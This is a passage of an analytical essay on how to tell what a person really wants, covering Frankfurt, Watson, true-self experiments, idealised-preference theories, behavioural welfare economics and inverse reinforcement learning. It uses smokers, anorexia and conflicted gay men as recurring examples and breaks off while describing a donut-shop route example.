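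Appetites can also contribute to what someone values. Watson points out that people value meals partly because they get hungry, and would feel a loss if tasteless capsules replaced food. He contrasts two men who have given up sex. One sees some value in sex but more in celibacy, so he is making a sacrifice. The other thinks his sexual inclinations are the devil's work and that he is giving up nothing. Smokers who want to quit differ in the same way. One expects to miss the cigarette after dinner, and another expects to miss only the relief from craving. The second smoker's craving gives her a reason to smoke because it is unpleasant, but Watson observes that this is a reason to get rid of the craving, and a nicotine patch might do that as well.

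Watson comes close to saying that a person's better judgement shows what she wants. His account therefore has trouble with people like Huckleberry Finn, whose feelings were a better guide than his judgement.

### Why stop at the second order?

Watson's main objection to Frankfurt is that a second-order volition is only one more desire. A smoker who wants her desire to abstain to win has three competing desires instead of two, and she may have doubts about the third as well. A gay man who wishes he didn't desire men may also wish he could stop wishing it, because he is tired of feeling ashamed. If a higher-order desire always outranks a lower one, this third-order wish prevails, at least until he forms a desire about it. If his wish not to desire men has authority without the backing of a higher-order desire, something other than its rank must give it that authority, and Frankfurt has to explain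 what.

Frankfurt anticipated the regress in 1971. He wrote that when a person identifies decisively with a desire, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders. In his view, someone who wants without reservation to be moved by his desire to concentrate on his work can say that no further question arises. Watson called this arbitrary, since it seems to mean only that the person refuses to consider desires of a still higher order. He added that if decisive commitment is what matters, a smoker can commit herself to quitting without having any desire about her desires.

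Frankfurt gave a better answer in 1987, comparing the smoker's position to checking a sum. Someone who has added the figures twice can stop without being arbitrary, because he is confident that a third check would give the same result. Similarly, a person is *wholehearted* about a desire if she backs it without unresolved conflict and expects that further thought would not change her mind. In a later paper Frankfurt explained wholeheartedness as a kind of satisfaction, meaning that she has no inclination to change her condition. The regress stops because satisfaction is the absence of restlessness rather than another desire she would have to endorse.

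Wholeheartedness stops the regress of desires, but many smokers are not wholehearted. A smoker who asks her brother for one thing on Sunday and the opposite on Tuesday may be divided about which desire she wants to win. Frankfurt says that someone with such an unresolved conflict is in danger of having no second-order volition at all. In that case, her brother could not discover what she really wants, because there would be no answer. A smoker can also become satisfied through exhaustion, if after a dozen failed attempts to quit she stops minding her craving and loses any inclination to fight it. Frankfurt requires that her calm come from understanding her own condition, but this may not exclude her, since an exhausted smoker may understand her condition very well.

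*Deep Brain Stimulation, Authenticity and Value* (Pugh, Maslen and Savulescu, 2017) takes up a practical difficulty raised by the bioethicists Alexandre Erler and Tony Hope. If a woman is trying to find out which of her desires is really hers so that she can decide which to back, it doesn't help to tell her that it will be whichever one she backs wholeheartedly.

Frankfurt also came to rely on what a person *cares* about. Unlike a passing want, caring guides what she does over months and years, and she would be dismayed to find it fading. A mother who cares about her daughter would be horrified to notice that she was losing interest in her, whereas many smokers would be relieved to lose interest in cigarettes. This gives her brother something more definite to ask about than wholeheartedness, and it distinguishes her from Jake, the patient who said that cocaine was his life.

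Frankfurt thought that people have limited control over what they care about. He describes a mother who decides, after careful thought, that it would be best to give up her child for adoption, but finds when the moment comes that she can't do it. She learns how much she cares about her child by failing to do what she decided. A man who has resolved to leave his male partner for the sake of his religion might learn how much he cares about his partner in the same way.

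Watson stops the regress differently, by arguing that a person can reject some of her values only by relying on others, so she can't step back from all of them at once and ask which are hers. The philosopher Adrian Piper objects in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self* that Watson has merely moved the regress from desires to values, unless he can give us reason to believe that we evaluate ourselves correctly. Watson could answer that the brother wants to know what his sister values, not whether she is right to value it, and that she can be wrong about what she values only if she is confused or dishonest with herself. But this answer is less convincing if someone else drilled her values into her.

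### When the wish to change is the doubtful one

A second-order desire can come from shame or pressure, like any other desire. Watson partly allows for this. He describes a person who learned as a child that divorce is always wrong and still recoils from it, although she now sees no reason to stay married. Her aversion feels like a moral conviction, and she feels guilty when she goes against it, but Watson doesn't count it as one of her values because she wouldn't defend it in a cool moment. For the same reason, he wouldn't count a smoker's vague unease about smoking if the smoker couldn't explain it. But his account doesn't exclude desires that come from shame or pressure when the person can defend them. A gay man, for example, might explain calmly, with quotations from scripture, why he ought not to desire men. By Watson's definition he values being rid of the desire, and if he is wholehearted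 about it, Frankfurt would agree that his desire for men is less truly his own.

Brain stimulation might produce even a second-order desire. Pugh and colleagues describe a seventy-year-old man with Parkinson's disease whose doctors treated him by stimulating part of his brain with electrodes. As a side effect, he developed sexual urges that he couldn't control and didn't want, much like Frankfurt's unwilling addict. They then consider a patient whose stimulation also makes him approve of such urges. He would resemble the willing addict, though the electrodes would have produced both the desire and his approval of it. They recommend asking patients what they think of such changes both with the current on and with it off. The brother can likewise ask his sister about quitting at different times, such as just after a cigarette, during a craving, and on good and bad days.

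A gay man may wish he didn't desire men, a woman with anorexia may want her desire not to eat to overcome her hunger, and a smoker may want to quit only because other people disapprove. Many observers will say that none of these people really wants what they say they want, but that the ordinary smoker really does want to quit. If observers judge this only by their belief that smoking is bad while eating and loving men are good, they have learned nothing about what these people want. They need to find differences between the cases that they could point out to someone with other values.

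One way to tell whether a person's wish to change comes from social pressure is to imagine that the pressure has gone. If a smoker would lose her wish to quit once her colleagues all took up smoking and her husband stopped complaining, she wanted approval, and she would have been as happy to smoke in secret. The ordinary smoker would still want to quit, because she hates the cough and fears cancer. A mother who wants to quit because smoke gives her son asthma attacks might lose the wish if he recovered, but smoking in secret wouldn't satisfy her while he was ill, because she cares about his breathing, not his opinion. Some gay men would stop wishing to change if their families and churches accepted them. Others long ago came to believe for themselves that their desires are wrong, and they would keep the wish.

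Pugh and colleagues propose looking at how well a desire fits with the rest of a person's values and reasonable beliefs over time. Someone can change radically and still be true to herself if she can make sense of the change through values she already held. Their example is Scrooge in *A Christmas Carol*. The ghosts persuade him to stop being a miser by showing him that he will die alone and despised, which he already thought was a bad way to end.

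Pugh and colleagues disagree with Jacinta Tan and colleagues, who hold that the extreme value some patients with anorexia place on being thin is a "pathological value" and therefore not the patient's own. *Emotion and Value in the Evaluation of Medical Decision-Making Capacity* reports one reason for this view, which is that patients are likely to stop overvaluing thinness when the disorder abates. That is inconclusive by itself, since people also stop valuing many things when they fall out of love. Pugh and colleagues object that Tan's approach lets doctors overrule patients about what the patients value. They conclude that a woman who has had anorexia for many years, and has built a coherent character around it, may hold its values as her own.

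Patients give mixed accounts. *How well does Anorexia Nervosa fit with personal values?* reports interviews in which participants saw extreme thinness as a sign of self-control, discipline and hard work, which they valued. One said that "to be the thinnest person in the room is quite an achievement". They also said that anorexia undermined their ability to live by some of their values concerning other people. *Defining Autonomy in Psychiatry* cites other interviews by Hope and colleagues, in which patients described a struggle and were not content with anorexia as a "life choice". The wish not to eat therefore fits some of the values many of these women hold and conflicts with others, and questions about thinness alone would not reveal that conflict.

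Judging what a person really wants by coherence is also biased towards whichever desire has had longer to shape their life. A preacher who has condemned homosexuality for thirty years has a wife, a congregation and a shelf of sermons that all fit his wish not to desire men. His desire for men fits very little of his life, because he has never let it influence how he lives.

To correct for this, the observer can ask what the person would lose, by their own standards, if the unwanted desire vanished overnight. The ordinary smoker would lose some pleasant moments and otherwise be glad, since a craving for cigarettes seldom serves anything else a smoker cares about. The preacher may value love and companionship as much as anyone in his congregation, and without his desire for men he might lose his only prospect of falling in love. (If he came to desire women instead, he might think he had lost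 nothing.) The woman with anorexia would be pleased to stop feeling hungry, but hunger keeps her alive, and she may want to see her sister's children grow up.

The ordinary smoker's wish to quit does well on all these measures. It would survive if nobody disapproved, it fits what she has long valued, and she would give up little that she cares about by acting on it. The wish of the smoker who fears disapproval fails at once. The other two cases depend on the individual. If a woman with anorexia has kept her wish not to eat for many years, among people who put no pressure on her, and knowing what she loses by it, then it probably is what she wants. Her brother may still refuse to lock the kitchen, but he should admit that he is doing so for her welfare, and not claim to know her wishes better than she does.

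### Observers and the "true self"

People who make such judgements may be consulting their own values without noticing. The American philosopher Joshua Knobe suspected this when he wrote in 2011 about Mark Pierpont, a Christian who had campaigned to help gay people overcome their desires while struggling with his own. The Dish's *The True Self* (2011) quotes Knobe's claim that where people locate Pierpont's true self will depend on whether they think a gay life is valuable. It also quotes the writer Noah Millman, who thought the real Pierpont was the man in conflict and wrote that the desires and the repression "both come from him."

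George Newman, Paul Bloom and Knobe tested the idea in experiments published in 2014. In one, 130 people read about someone whose behaviour had changed for better or worse, such as by giving up or taking up heavy drinking. They then said whether the change came from the person's true self, meaning the deepest and most essential part, or from a surface self learned from society. People more often credited improvements to the true self. In another experiment, with 201 people, liberals and conservatives each tended to see the true self in changes that matched their own politics. A third experiment described a Christian who believed homosexuality was wrong but desired men. Liberals were more likely than conservatives to see the desire as part of his true self.

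Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated the first two experiments with 803 Americans. On average, participants attributed 2.72 of four changes for the better to the true self, and 2.14 of four changes for the worse. The gap was much wider for drinking. When the person stopped drinking, 65% attributed the change to the true self, compared with 35% when the person started. But participants were more likely to see the true self in a boss who changed for the worse than in one who changed for the better (59% against 44%), and the direction of change made no clear difference for romantic partners.

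Politics had a much larger effect than in the original experiment. Lee and Feldman asked participants to rate, on a nine-point scale, how far a person's true self had emerged after a change. For changes that conservatives were expected to favour, such as an atheist becoming religious or a gay person becoming heterosexual, conservatives averaged 6.63 and liberals 4.89. For changes that liberals were expected to favour, such as a sexist coming to believe in equality, liberals averaged 6.11 and conservatives 5.57. This gap may be smaller because some of these changes, such as a greedy person becoming generous, appeal to almost everyone. Participants also tended to see more of the true self in changes they thought fitted social norms, but those correlations were weak.

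These participants were judging people who had changed, whereas Frankfurt's addicts have conflicting desires at the same time. In *Second-Order Desires Are Not What Matters* (2024), Knobe applies the findings to Frankfurt's kind of case. Sandra craves heroin and wishes she didn't, and most people think the craving is no part of her true self. In a second version, Sandra feels a strong aversion to heroin and wishes she didn't, because all her friends use it and she wants to fit in. She rejects the aversion too, yet people tend to think it belongs to her true self. Knobe concludes that people discount the craving because heroin is bad, and that Sandra's rejection of it doesn't affect their judgement.

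That goes a little too far, because an observer could distrust Sandra's wish to use heroin on the grounds that it comes from pressure to fit in, whatever he thinks of heroin. To keep judgments of good and bad from influencing the answer, Knobe adds a case in which Sandra is a student who stays up at night reading about one subject but always concludes on reflection that she should study another. He reports that most people associate her true self with the subject she reads about at night. This is awkward for Frankfurt and Watson, though the reading may just be good evidence of what she would enjoy studying.

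Observers' own views can also affect how they apply Watson's account. Newman, De Freitas and Knobe (2014), in *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment*, report that people's moral views affect what they think someone values and whether they think he has shown weakness of will. A brother who disapproves of smoking may therefore sincerely report that his sister values her health above her cigarettes, when she has told him only that she sometimes worries about her lungs.

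None of this proves that people are right when they judge that someone's true self is good. As Pugh and colleagues point out, it could be bad. The experiments also don't prove that every such judgement merely projects the observer's own values, since he may have evidence for it. He can test his judgement by reversing the case, as Knobe does with Sandra. If he trusts a smoker's wish to quit because she has held it for years and gives her own reasons, he should give the same weight to a gay man's wish to change when the man has held it as long and reasons as independently. If he won't, he is relying on his own view of how people should live.

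## What a person would want with full information and self-control

A brother who worries that he is reading his own values into his sister can ask what she would want if she knew the relevant facts, felt calm and reasoned well. This is her *idealised preference*. It may differ from everything she has said or done, so she can be wrong about what she wants, but it depends on what she is like and not on what he approves of. A woman who smokes "light" cigarettes because she believes they are harmless would probably stop preferring them if she learned the truth. The smoker who buys a pack on the way home from her doctor already knows the risks, so it is less obvious how her idealised preference would differ from her current one.

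### Brandt, Harsanyi and Railton

The American philosopher Richard Brandt proposed in 1979 that a desire is rational if it would survive what he called cognitive psychotherapy. The patient repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at moments when they could make a difference, and nobody tells her what to value. A smoker who knows the risks may know them only as percentages. In Brandt's therapy, whenever she reached for the pack, she would picture an oxygen cylinder beside her bed, as well as the relief of smoking. Brandt would count her desire to smoke as irrational if it then faded and rational if it survived, wherever it came from.

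A craving can pass this test too easily. If Holton and Berridge are right that an addict's desire barely responds to her beliefs, it could survive vivid exposure to the facts, much as a fear of heights can survive a close inspection of the railing. Vivid facts can also end desires that have nothing wrong with them. A man who pictured his friends' intestines at every meal might stop wanting to eat with them, even though he had learned no good reason to stop.

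John Harsanyi, a Hungarian-American economist, had set a stricter standard in 1977. He contrasted the preferences people show in their behaviour, which may come from false beliefs, careless thinking or strong emotion, with their true preferences, which are those they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in the state of mind most conducive to rational choice. For a smoker who already knows the facts, the requirement about her state of mind matters most. A craving is not conducive to rational choice, so Tuesday's message to her brother would not count as evidence of her true preferences. But without the craving, she would lose her main reason to smoke and would also have no use for nicotine gum or a clinic. If her brother bought only what she would want for herself in that state, she would go through withdrawal without help.

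The American philosopher Peter Railton avoided this problem in 1986 by treating the idealised person as an adviser. On his theory, what is good for someone is what a fully informed and rational version of her would want her *actual* self to want. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill in a foreign country and longs for milk. Lonnie doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want his actual self to drink clear fluids.

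The adviser likewise treats the smoker's addiction as one of the facts. She doesn't crave nicotine herself, but she knows exactly how an evening of craving will feel and has to imagine living through it. She might tell the smoker to start with nicotine gum and avoid the pub until June, but tell a ninety-year-old woman to keep her evening cigarette and stop feeling guilty about it.

The adviser also knows things that no real person can find out. A smoker who knows only that about one attempt in six succeeds may reasonably not try this year. Her adviser, who knows that an attempt in June would succeed, wants her to make it. Railton's theory explains how she can decide sensibly on the evidence she has and still miss what is good for her, but her brother can't use it to decide what to buy when he goes shopping.

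Full information sometimes settles the matter when the doubtful desire is a person's wish to change. A gay man who wants to stop desiring men because he believes that no gay couple stays together would probably drop the wish if he knew more couples. If he wants to change because he believes that God forbids such love, his adviser must know whether God does, and people who disagree about that will disagree about what the adviser would say. A woman with anorexia may already know the medical facts about starvation better than her brother does. An adviser who no longer had the illness might well want her to eat, but she could ask why she should listen to someone so unlike her.

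### An adviser who has lived every life

The philosophers David Sobel and Connie Rosati developed that question into objections to the whole approach. Sobel argued in 1994 that the adviser has to know what each possible life is like from the inside, because a description leaves too much out. He thought no single person could know this about every life. His example was an Amish person who grows up with little idea of how other people live. Someone who remembers nightclubs and universities can't experience that life as the Amish do.

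The adviser might live the lives one after another, but the early ones would then affect how she experienced the later ones. She might instead forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end. Sobel sees no reason to trust her final verdict over the different ones she reached along the way, and he suspects that suddenly recovering so many memories could drive her mad. Even if she stayed sane, she might see her actual self's narrow life as most people see life after severe brain damage, and want it to end.

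Rosati argued in 1995 that so much information and experience would change the adviser's personality. The actual woman might then have no reason to follow her advice. If a jazz singer who smokes hears that her fully informed self wants her to leave the clubs and take up birdwatching, she may fairly object that this self sounds like a different person.

Railton can reply that the adviser's own love of birds is irrelevant, because she has to say what she wants for the singer, given the singer's tastes. This reply works well for hobbies but less well for Sobel's adviser who wishes the narrow life were over. She needs a view of which lives are worth living, and it can't simply be the singer's view, or she would add nothing to it.

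A more modest theory could also use an adviser who doesn't know everything. The smoker is comparing only two lives, smoking and having quit, and millions of people have lived both. Someone who gave up five years ago remembers the craving, the withdrawal and what came afterwards, and is still recognisably the same person. But ex-smokers are the people for whom quitting worked, and they may have forgotten how bad the first month was. People who stopped for a year and then went back to smoking also know both lives, and some of them might advise against quitting.

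Rosati later suggested that what a person would want in some improved condition matters only if she would care about it under ordinary good conditions, when she is awake, sober and calm and isn't overlooking anything she could easily find out. Most smokers would care what they would think after a year without cigarettes. But a woman with anorexia might not care what she would think after gaining weight, because she expects treatment to talk her out of what she values. Under Rosati's test, what she would want after gaining weight then has no authority, unless starvation has affected her thinking so much that her present conditions aren't good ones.

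In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, proposed that a future superintelligent machine should act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. The machine would act only where these extrapolated wishes largely agreed, so it would have to work out what everyone would want under those conditions. Sobel and Rosati doubt that anybody can do this even for one person.

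### Fruit or cake at the front

Economists came to idealised preference by a more practical route. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein describe a cafeteria whose customers tend to take whatever they see first. Whether the man at the lunch counter takes fruit or cake depends on which the manager puts at the front. She has to put something there, so she can't avoid influencing him. Thaler and Sunstein advise her to leave everything on sale but arrange it to make customers better off "as judged by themselves". They think people often choose badly by this standard, because they would have chosen differently with full attention, complete information, unlimited powers of reasoning and complete self-control.

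The phrase "as judged by themselves" doesn't specify when the customer judges. At breakfast the man plans to eat well, so he would thank the manager for moving the fruit. After lunch he may be happy with whatever he took, so both arrangements would pass the test. The smoker's answers differ even more, because on Sunday she approves of having no cigarettes in the house and on Tuesday she objects.

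Sunstein has since loosened the standard. *Behavioral Welfare Economics* treats deference to people's own judgement as a presumption that facts about their welfare can rebut. People may die early or become seriously ill in pursuit of the ends they chose, and gain far too little in return. This is plausibly true of many smokers, but a government that acts on it relies on a view of what makes a life go well, and can no longer claim to be giving the smoker what she wants.

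### A rational agent inside the smoker

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, attack the assumption that people have true preferences for the manager to serve. By preference purification they mean taking a person's choices, removing the effects of supposed errors, and treating what remains as what she really prefers. They argue that this pictures a human being as a rational agent inside a psychological shell. The agent has a consistent ranking of the options, but the shell's poor attention and weak will distort it when she chooses.

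The man in the cafeteria can see both desserts and knows what is in them, and he makes no error in reasoning whichever he takes. Seeing the cake first makes him feel like cake. Even with unlimited knowledge and intelligence, he might still feel like whatever he saw first, because neither logic nor knowledge of nutrition determines which dessert a person fancies. A manager who looks for his purified preference assumes that he ranks the desserts independently of the display, but nothing in his psychology gives her reason to expect that.

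Adding complete self-control doesn't help identify what a person really wants, because self-control is only the power to carry out a decision. With complete self-control on Sunday, the smoker would keep to her plan and abstain. With complete self-control on Tuesday, she could ignore her nagging colleagues and enjoy her cigarette. Someone who says that complete self-control would stop her smoking is already assuming that she wants to stop.

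A defender can reply that people correct one another's choices all the time without believing in inner agents. If the man takes a slice of cake without knowing that it contains walnuts, to which he is allergic, anyone can see that he didn't want that slice, because he wants to stay out of hospital and would say so. Hausman, the philosopher who criticised revealed preference, doubted several parts of the objection. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) acknowledge in their reply to him, *On the Econ within*, that he doesn't fully endorse the approach they criticise. The walnut case shows that some corrections are harmless. The objection is strongest when the person knows all the facts and more than one ranking of his options remains.

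*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification by distinguishing procedural rationality, which concerns how a person reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether her attitudes fit together. On the structural account, the Econ (Thaler and Sunstein's name for the perfectly rational person of economics textbooks) is a standard for judging a person's attitudes. This avoids the implausible assumption that there is an Econ inside her, but it doesn't settle which attitude should give way when two conflict. A smoker who wants to quit could make her attitudes coherent by giving up cigarettes or by giving up the wish to quit.

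Sugden prefers to value opportunity rather than look for true preferences. For him, a cafeteria that sells fruit and cake serves the man better than one that sells only fruit, whatever he ends up wanting and however often he changes his mind. Thoma (2020), writing about Sugden's book, describes the ideal behind traditional welfare economics as anti-paternalist, partly because it shows humility about other people's interests. Sugden's criterion preserves this humility when people's choices are inconsistent. It also gives the manager no reason to put the fruit first, since the same food is available in either order.

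The criterion is a worse fit for smokers who want to limit their own opportunities. The bank's contract in Mindanao gave smokers a new option on the day they signed, then made smoking more expensive for six months. Sugden answers that a responsible person treats whatever she chooses at any time as her own choice, so she has no general wish to restrict her future choices. Such a person is admirable, but the woman who asks her brother never to buy her cigarettes again isn't like that, and she may find it odd to hear that he would serve her best by ignoring her request.

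### Comparisons that a person never reverses

The criterion in *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) also doesn't rely on true preferences, but it keeps choice as the standard. *Behavioral Welfare Economics* (Bernheim, 2008), a lecture with the same title as Sunstein's paper, gives two reasons for deferring to choice: either people on the whole do better when they get what they would choose, or getting it is good in itself.

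In this framework, a choice situation consists of a set of options and a condition, such as the time at which someone chooses or the order in which she sees the options. By Bernheim and Rangel's criterion, x is unambiguously better than y if she never chooses y when x is available. Suppose a smoker picks gum over patches, patches over lozenges, and lozenges over gum, but picks gum when all three are available. Her choices between pairs form a cycle, so the usual theory can't rank the products. The criterion ranks gum above patches and patches above lozenges. It leaves gum and lozenges unranked, because she has chosen each when the other was available. This ranking has no cycle, and gum comes out best when all three are available.

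Bernheim argues that this criterion is as strict as it should be for anyone who wants to respect choice. A weaker criterion would ignore some comparisons that a person always makes the same way, while a stronger one would sometimes imply that she could have done better than an option she chose. Under Bernheim's criterion, then, no policy can improve on a choice, as long as that choice is among those that count.

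The criterion can't rank smoking on Thursday against abstaining, which is the comparison that the smoker, her brother and the government all care about. As with the grocery customer's carrots and crisps, neither option is unambiguously better, because she chooses on Sunday to abstain and on Thursday to smoke.

The criterion can still set limits. Bernheim gives the example of a person who would accept anywhere from $3 to $5 for an object, depending on how someone presents the offer. Owning it is then worth between $3 and $5 to her, and the criterion can't narrow that range. If the smoker would refuse Thursday's pack on Sunday even as a gift, but would pay up to $14 for it on Thursday, then by this criterion she is worse off buying it for $15 than going without. At the shop price of $10, the criterion can't determine which is better for her.

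Under Bernheim's rule, a cigarette ordered in advance and one chosen during a craving are the same good, though someone might object that they differ. The rule is that an option includes the state a person is in when they experience it, but not the state they are in when they choose it. For example, a meal eaten while hungry is the same option however hungry the man was when he ordered it. On both Sunday and Thursday, the smoker is choosing whether to smoke on Thursday, when she will have a craving, and the only difference is that she has no craving when she chooses on Sunday.

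### Which choices to leave out

Bernheim and Rangel can say which option is better for the smoker only by excluding one of the two conflicting choices, and Bernheim is wary of most reasons for doing so. Economists often trust the advance choice because the smoker makes it away from temptation. Bernheim answers that people may fully appreciate a reward only when it is in front of them, and may think about it too abstractly beforehand.

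Asking the smoker which of her choices should count doesn't settle the matter either. She would have to answer before Thursday's choice, so her answer would be one more judgement from a distance. Giving that answer more weight because it is a choice about choices would start a regress, since she could then be asked to choose whether it should have that weight, and so on without end. Frankfurt had much the same problem with desires about desires.

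Another idea is to go by what a smoker usually prefers and ignore the exceptions, but the result depends on what one counts. Counting days favours abstaining, while counting the decisions she actually faces could favour smoking, since she lights up twenty times a day and seldom gets the chance to commit herself to abstaining. The rare decision may also be the better one, for instance if it is the only one she makes with the facts clearly in mind.

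Bernheim also considers counting only decisions that a person makes all at once, because decisions made in stages can set her present wishes against her later ones. The best plan for a present-biased person who is dividing a fixed budget over time is then the one she prefers at the first moment. This is because later choices can't affect the past, so they never show how her later selves would rank whole lives, including the part already behind them. That doesn't seem a good reason to let a smoker's wishes at the start of the year overrule her wishes in December.

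Bernheim thinks the most promising reason to exclude a choice as evidence of what a person wants is that the person processed the facts incorrectly. In his example, someone chooses x when he hears the options described, but y when he has to read part of the description. If the room was dark when he had to read, his choice of x is the better guide to what he wants.

In a 2016 paper Bernheim turned this into a definition of a mistake. A choice is mistaken if the person misunderstands her options or their consequences in a way that conflicts with information available to her, and would choose a different option without that misunderstanding. In his example, Norma has to choose between a red box of apples and a yellow box of pears. She has looked inside both but now thinks the yellow box holds bananas, her favourite, so she takes it. If she would take the red box after looking again, she made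 a mistake. The definition gives economists no grounds to overrule her preference for one fruit over another.

On this definition, regret alone doesn't show that a choice was a mistake. If Norma says she wishes she had taken the apples, she may just feel differently now. But if she says "I forgot there were pears in this box", she has identified the error. A smoker tells her brother more by saying she had forgotten that one cigarette always becomes ten than by saying at bedtime that she wishes she hadn't smoked.

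For addiction, Bernheim relies on the evidence behind the 2004 cue-triggered model, which shows that drugs make the brain overestimate the reward a cue predicts. Choices that follow such cues rest on bad information, so he doesn't count them as evidence of what the person wants. He calls this foundation narrow and refuses to extend it to everyone who gives in to temptation. He suspects that the general preference for the long view may come from "successful workaholics believing that everyone else ought to be more like them". If a man plans to eat salad and then eats cake, Bernheim therefore doesn't judge which one he really wanted, unless there is evidence that the man misunderstood something when he chose.

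The two kinds of evidence can conflict when applied to a smoker. Nadia tells herself that one cigarette won't matter. She is probably wrong, and a few questions about her last attempt to quit would expose the error, so her choice doesn't count. Ruth lights up even though she thinks she shouldn't. She can say exactly how little she will enjoy the cigarette and how much she will smoke tomorrow. Her answers show that she understands her options perfectly, which makes her cigarette a choice to respect, but it doesn't count if the test is what nicotine has done to her brain. Bernheim would need to show that a faulty signal can amount to a misunderstanding even in someone who holds no false belief.

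The observer has to scrutinize Sunday's choice in the same way, because a smoker who underestimates Thursday's craving also misunderstands what she is choosing. If the observer excludes both choices, then trivially she never chooses any of the options. The framework avoids this absurdity by requiring at least one admissible choice from every set of options, so somebody has to find or create conditions under which she chooses well.

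Bernheim suggests how to do that in an example about saving. Norman understands little about money and saves nothing. Advertisements showing happy pensioners on cruise ships would get him to save 10% of his income, but he would understand no more than before, so neither choice counts. If he worked through the facts with an expert who made no recommendation, he would save 8%, and if he then had to choose between 0% and 10%, he would take 10%. The advertisements therefore leave him better off by his own standard. A counsellor could do the same for a smoker, and would be much easier to find than Railton's adviser. But if the smoker left understanding everything, chose to abstain next Thursday and then smoked on the day with equal understanding, both choices would count, and the criterion would again not settle what she wanted.

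The counsellor would also have to check that the session taught her something. Bernheim describes an experiment in which he and two colleagues offered people pairs of investments with the same value, such as $24 in 15 days and $10 growing at 6% a day, compounded, for 15 days. Anyone who would pay different prices for the two, and who also failed a test on compound interest, had probably misunderstood the second. Lessons on compound interest raised test scores and moved people's valuations in the right direction on average, but left people no better off overall. They had responded to the motivational parts of the lesson rather than its substance, so they changed their valuations indiscriminately. A frightening talk about lung cancer could similarly make people quit smoking without helping them judge whether quitting was worth it.

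Bernheim, like Infante and colleagues, doubts that people have true preferences already formed in their heads. He thinks people weigh the different aspects of their experience only when they have to choose or answer a question, and may weigh them differently each time. If so, a smoker can contradict herself without making a mistake, and an economist has to accept that some of her options can't be ranked.

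### Inferring preferences from mistakes

In *Choices, situations, and happiness*, Kőszegi and Rabin (2008) argue that an economist could never determine a person's welfare from her choices alone, even if she were perfectly rational and the economist could observe them all. Like the person who won't get rid of her candy, a smoker might be happiest on a "non-smoking" farm, free of temptation, but never choose to go because the decision would make her feel weak. By Bernheim and Rangel's criterion, home would be better for her because she always chooses to stay there.

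Kőszegi and Rabin would therefore also use reports of happiness. If a person always takes x when she could have y, but is happier when y is all she can have, an economist can tell which situation is better for her without deciding whether taking x was a mistake. Bernheim agrees that such reports are useful for predicting what people would choose with better information, but he doesn't take them at face value. People who have had a colostomy report being about as happy as everyone else, perhaps because they now use the middle of the scale for a different kind of normal day, yet many would pay a large sum to reverse it. For similar reasons, he denies that Gruber and Mullainathan's finding about cigarette taxes proves anything about smokers' well-being. This seems too strong, since he offers no evidence that smokers changed how they use the scale when taxes rose, but he is right that the surveys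 can't rule it out.

Kőszegi and Rabin also show how an observer can learn a person's beliefs from her bets and then use them to infer her other preferences. For example, a woman who only wants more money sees a fair coin land heads three times. She then prefers a bet that pays $85 on heads and $120 on tails to one that pays $120 on heads and $90 on tails, though the second pays $2.50 more on average. After three tails, she accepts a lower average payoff to bet on heads, and before any flips she takes whichever bet pays more on average. She evidently believes that after a run of one side, the other is more likely.

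That belief helps to interpret a choice in which her preferences are not obvious. After three heads, she prefers a bet that gives her four apples on heads and four oranges on tails to one that gives her five oranges on heads and five apples on tails. Since she expects tails, she must think the first bet will probably bring four oranges and the second five apples. She gives up a piece of fruit to get oranges, so she likes them more than apples. An observer who assumed she understood coins would have found her choice baffling.

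Kőszegi and Rabin want economists to study addiction in the same way, for example by asking whether sixteen-year-olds who start smoking underestimate how strongly they will crave cigarettes. If a girl bets that she will have stopped within five years and is very likely to lose, an observer can't tell from her first packs how she would rank thirty years of smoking. The observer has to find out how she would choose if she expected to get hooked.

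Bernheim points out that the betting method works only if money is worth the same to the person betting however the bet turns out, and if the observer knows the true odds. Both conditions may fail for a smoker, who could value $100 more in a year when she is still paying for a pack a day. He would instead ask her about facts she could check. In his example, Norma will pay $60 for a ticket that is worth $100 if she passes a physics test. She remembers passing 70% of her science tests but passed 90%, and once reminded of this she will pay $80. If she had turned the ticket down at $70, her poor memory would have cost her $10. A smoker who thinks she usually stops at one cigarette could check her bank statements for packs bought the next day, and then decide again whether to light it.

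## Working out preferences from behaviour that may be biased

The programmer of an app that orders a smoker's groceries has the same problem as her brother, but the programmer may have only her receipts as evidence. Kőszegi and Rabin worked backwards from a woman's bets to her beliefs about coins, and from those beliefs to her liking for oranges. In *inverse planning*, a computer works backwards in a similar way. The programmer writes a model of how a person with given desires and beliefs would act, and the computer looks for the desires and beliefs that make her actual behaviour likely. Computer scientists also call this method inverse reinforcement learning, and a person's utilities her reward function.

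The usual model assumes that people do what is best by their own lights, apart from random slips. The probability of choosing an option is then proportional to

e^(αU)

where U is the option's utility and α measures how reliably the person picks the better one. If α is 0 she chooses at random, and if it is very large she hardly ever slips.

Suppose α is 1 and a smoker's two options each evening, smoking and abstaining, differ in utility by 1. She then picks the better one 73% of the time. Smoking on thirty evenings in a row is about ten trillion times more likely if smoking is her better option than if abstaining is. Lowering α doesn't help much, because even at 0 she would choose the worse option only half the time. A computer using this model will therefore infer that a daily smoker values smoking. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent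 Agents*, give the example of someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets smoking. They point out that a model could predict her behaviour well and still be wrong about what she values.

### Two routes past a donut shop

Evans and colleagues allowed for false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting as well as random slips. In their examples, people walk around a small map with a vegetarian cafe, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut shop. One man takes the shortest route to the cafe but goes into one of the donut branches on the way. Another reaches the cafe by a longer route that avoids that branch.

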